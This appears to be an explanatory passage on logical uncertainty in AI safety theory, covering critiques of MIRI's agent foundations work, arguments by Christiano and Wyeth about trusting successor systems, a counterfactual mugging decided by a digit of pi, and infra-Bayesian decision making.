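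Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the detailed objections, though it does not cover logical induction, which was then unpublished. One reviewer of the inductive coherence paper thought that it aimed at perfection rather than safety. A system that misses a pattern can still be safe if it is suitably unsure. An inductively coherent system, however, may be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself given more time. This reviewer preferred work like correcting Q-learning, a popular trial-and-error learning method that systematically overestimates how good its options are. Another reviewer suspected that no procedure can determine how close an early estimate is to its final value.

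Soares agreed with many of the criticisms. Before the review, he had estimated a 60 per cent chance that the outside reviewers would respond to the inductive coherence paper with a "meh". He thought this paper and the one on delayed answers mattered mainly in combination, because trying to unite them had led to logical induction. He answered the complaint about the algorithm's doubly exponential running time by saying that the existing ideal methods are uncomputable, so a computable one is progress. Logical induction partly addresses the first objection, since it comes with results on calibration, but it doesn't address the one about early estimates, because its guarantees also hold only in the long run.

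Several reviewers expected practical AI systems to rely on heuristics, to which the paradoxes of formal logic would not apply. Soares accepted the premise but replied that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates something that wouldn't work. He traced the disagreement to two other questions that no theorem about logical uncertainty settles: how hard it is to make a very capable system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI comes first.

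### Christiano's position

Christiano was the most optimistic of the four advisers about MIRI's work, but he was not convinced that trust in successors needed its own theory. He explains why in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. Suppose an AI system shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do. The value of building a particular successor is one such quantity. If the system does not predictably overestimate or underestimate that value, it will give the successor the right weight in its decisions. Christiano therefore expects developers either to solve the problem on the way to human-level AI or to be able to hand it over safely to a human-level system.

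One reply is that a long series of self-modifications requires extreme confidence in each one. Christiano answers that the series need not be long. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than 13 times as productive, by which time it has made the earlier design work obsolete. If each change had an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the risk over ten changes would be just under 10 per cent, whereas over a billion changes failure would be practically certain. He also points out that older versions can watch newer ones.

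Another worry is that if the first system wrongly rejects some valid form of reasoning, it would design successors that reject it too. Christiano thinks a system trying to predict accurately would come to accept any form of reasoning that improves its predictions. In his view, people trust their own judgement because of its track record, not an axiom, much as they trust a wise colleague. He grants that nobody has explained how a reasoner learns that a source is trustworthy, or how the result of a deduction can count as evidence.

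This is a good argument against treating trust in successors as a separate problem. It is a weaker argument against needing a theory of logical uncertainty, because it assumes a system that already makes good estimates about calculations it can't run. Christiano expects such a system to exist whether or not anyone can explain why its estimates are good, but Soares considered that explanation nearly essential for safety.

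### Uncertainty about a trained network

In November 2025 Wyeth, who has proved many of the recent results on reflective oracles, questioned the original case in *Considering the Relevance of Computational Uncertainty for AI Safety*. He argues that it belonged to an older plan, in which people would write an AI program they understood and the program would improve its own code. The program would need reasons to trust code it had written but could not run in advance. Today's systems consist of vast numbers of learned parameters that nobody can read. An AI software engineer would probably train a new network as its successor instead of editing its own parameters.

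Wyeth compares our uncertainty about such a network to that of a neuroscientist who watches a detailed live recording of someone's brain and tries to predict their next words. Her best model is too slow to use on all the data, so she relies on a few summary measurements, and she might as well have instruments that record only those. Similarly, we can run a network on any input, but we don't know which inputs it will meet. We can test it and generalise from the results, as psychologists do with people. Wyeth concludes that our uncertainty about the network might as well be ordinary scientific uncertainty.

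On this view, if people can align the first AI engineer more intelligent than they are, that engineer should be able to align its successor by similar means. Wyeth stresses that the argument depends on people aligning the first one, so it does not show that they can leave alignment to AI systems. It shows only that the obstacle is alignment itself, not a missing theory of logical uncertainty.

He also thinks that the general problem is intractable, and roughly as hard as the major problems of computational complexity theory. For example, to prove that one half is the best quick estimate of a bit hidden by a code, one would have to prove that no fast program can break the code, which in typical cases would also prove that P is not equal to NP. Wyeth therefore wants researchers to isolate the parts of the problem that must be solved for safety. The difficulty is real for anyone who wants the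 best possible estimates with a known amount of computation, but it is less of an obstacle to defining good estimates. The definition of a logical inductor compares prices with whatever fast traders can find, and nobody has to know what that is.

Wyeth grants several points to the other side:

- A theory of logical uncertainty could help to define what a person would want after thinking for longer, which a system that acts on the person's behalf might need to know.
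- Asking which calculations people know how to delegate might show which kinds of AI they can build safely. He has more sympathy for this argument but doubts that it identifies the main obstacle.
- Demski may have good reasons for thinking that trust between people and AI systems depends on understanding this kind of uncertainty.
- Many of the older theoretical problems have not gone away. They have become less visible, because deep learning works without anyone having to solve them.

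Soares's point about heuristics, made nine years earlier, is also a partial reply. Testing can show how a network behaves on inputs like those tested, but not why its reasoning should remain reliable on other inputs. Wyeth agrees that someone has to understand the training process better, but he expects that understanding to come from something more like a chemistry of deep learning than from a theory of computation.

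In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) show how designers can work around the issue. They describe a system that gives probabilities to statements in ordinary language, including statements about mathematics and code. The system can propose a proof sketch and use it to become more confident of a conjecture. They measure its accuracy by its distance from an ideal Bayesian answer, and treat the effect of limited computing power as approximation error. Their safety argument does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The main argument therefore needs no theory of logical uncertainty, but such a theory might help with the mistakes it leaves out.

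### A mugging decided by a digit of pi

A version of the counterfactual mugging puzzle shows that logical uncertainty also matters for decision theory. A reliable predictor asks an agent for $100 if the millionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit is even, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd.

Before anyone calculates the digit, the agent gives each parity a probability of one half. A policy of paying is then worth

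$$\tfrac12\times\$10{,}000-\tfrac12\times\$100=\$4{,}950$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The digit is in fact odd. Once the agent has calculated it, paying simply costs $100.

In the original puzzle, the predictor tosses a coin. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory recommends paying even after the coin has landed the wrong way, because the agent should follow the policy that looked best before it saw the result. To apply this advice to pi, the agent must keep using a prior in which the digit was unknown. It should pay if that prior gave "even" a probability above 1/101. A logically omniscient prior gives "even" a probability of 0, so an agent with such a prior refuses to pay.

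The choice matters even to someone who would refuse. If an agent hasn't calculated the digit and can design a successor to play in its place, it does best, by its own estimate, to design one that pays. A successor that calculates the digit and refuses departs from a policy its designer had good reason to want. Over 1,000 games with different digits, about half of them odd, an agent that always pays finishes about $4.95 million ahead of one that always refuses.

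The dispute is whether such a prior makes sense. A coin could have landed the other way, but a world in which the millionth digit of pi is even is contradictory. An agent that keeps the prior forever must keep making sacrifices for that world, even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. It is also unclear what the predictor would do there, since anything follows from a contradiction.

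Even someone who accepts the idea has to choose when to fix the prior. Suppose the agent uses the prices of a logical inductor. On the first day, the standard algorithm prices both "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" at $0, so paying and refusing seem equally good. After the calculation, the agent refuses. It pays only if the prior comes from some time in between, and no accepted principle determines which time. The repeated game gives a good reason to pay as a general policy, but it does not determine how much weight an agent should give to a particular contradiction.

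### Doing without a single probability

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel introduced in 2020, does not require a probability for every unfinished calculation. In its simplest form, it represents an agent's beliefs as a convex set of probability distributions, as an incomplete model does. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff across the set.

Suppose someone offers to buy or sell a ticket for $0.30 that pays $1 if a late digit of pi is a 7. If the agent's set contains every probability from 0 to 1, buying could lose $0.30 on average and selling could lose $0.70, so the agent does neither. If experience with other digits has narrowed the range to 0.08 to 0.12, the agent sells, because even in the worst case it expects to gain $0.18.

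Supporters say this gives an agent useful guarantees in worlds too complex for it to describe fully, including worlds that contain the agent itself. The agent needs only hypotheses that capture some regularities, and these can be simple enough to compute with. Supporters also say it handles problems involving predictors well. The update rule records the payoffs that the agent's policy would have secured if its observation had been different. The agent can therefore pay in the coin version of counterfactual mugging without a separate rule that tells it to ignore what it has learned.

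In the digit of pi case, whether the agent pays depends on its initial set. If the probability of "even" could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case for paying is a loss of $100, so the agent refuses. If the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst case is an expected gain of 0.4 × $10,000 − 0.6 × $100 = $3,940, so the agent pays. The agent no longer needs an exact prior for the digit, but someone still has to decide how wide a range of probabilities the initial set should allow.
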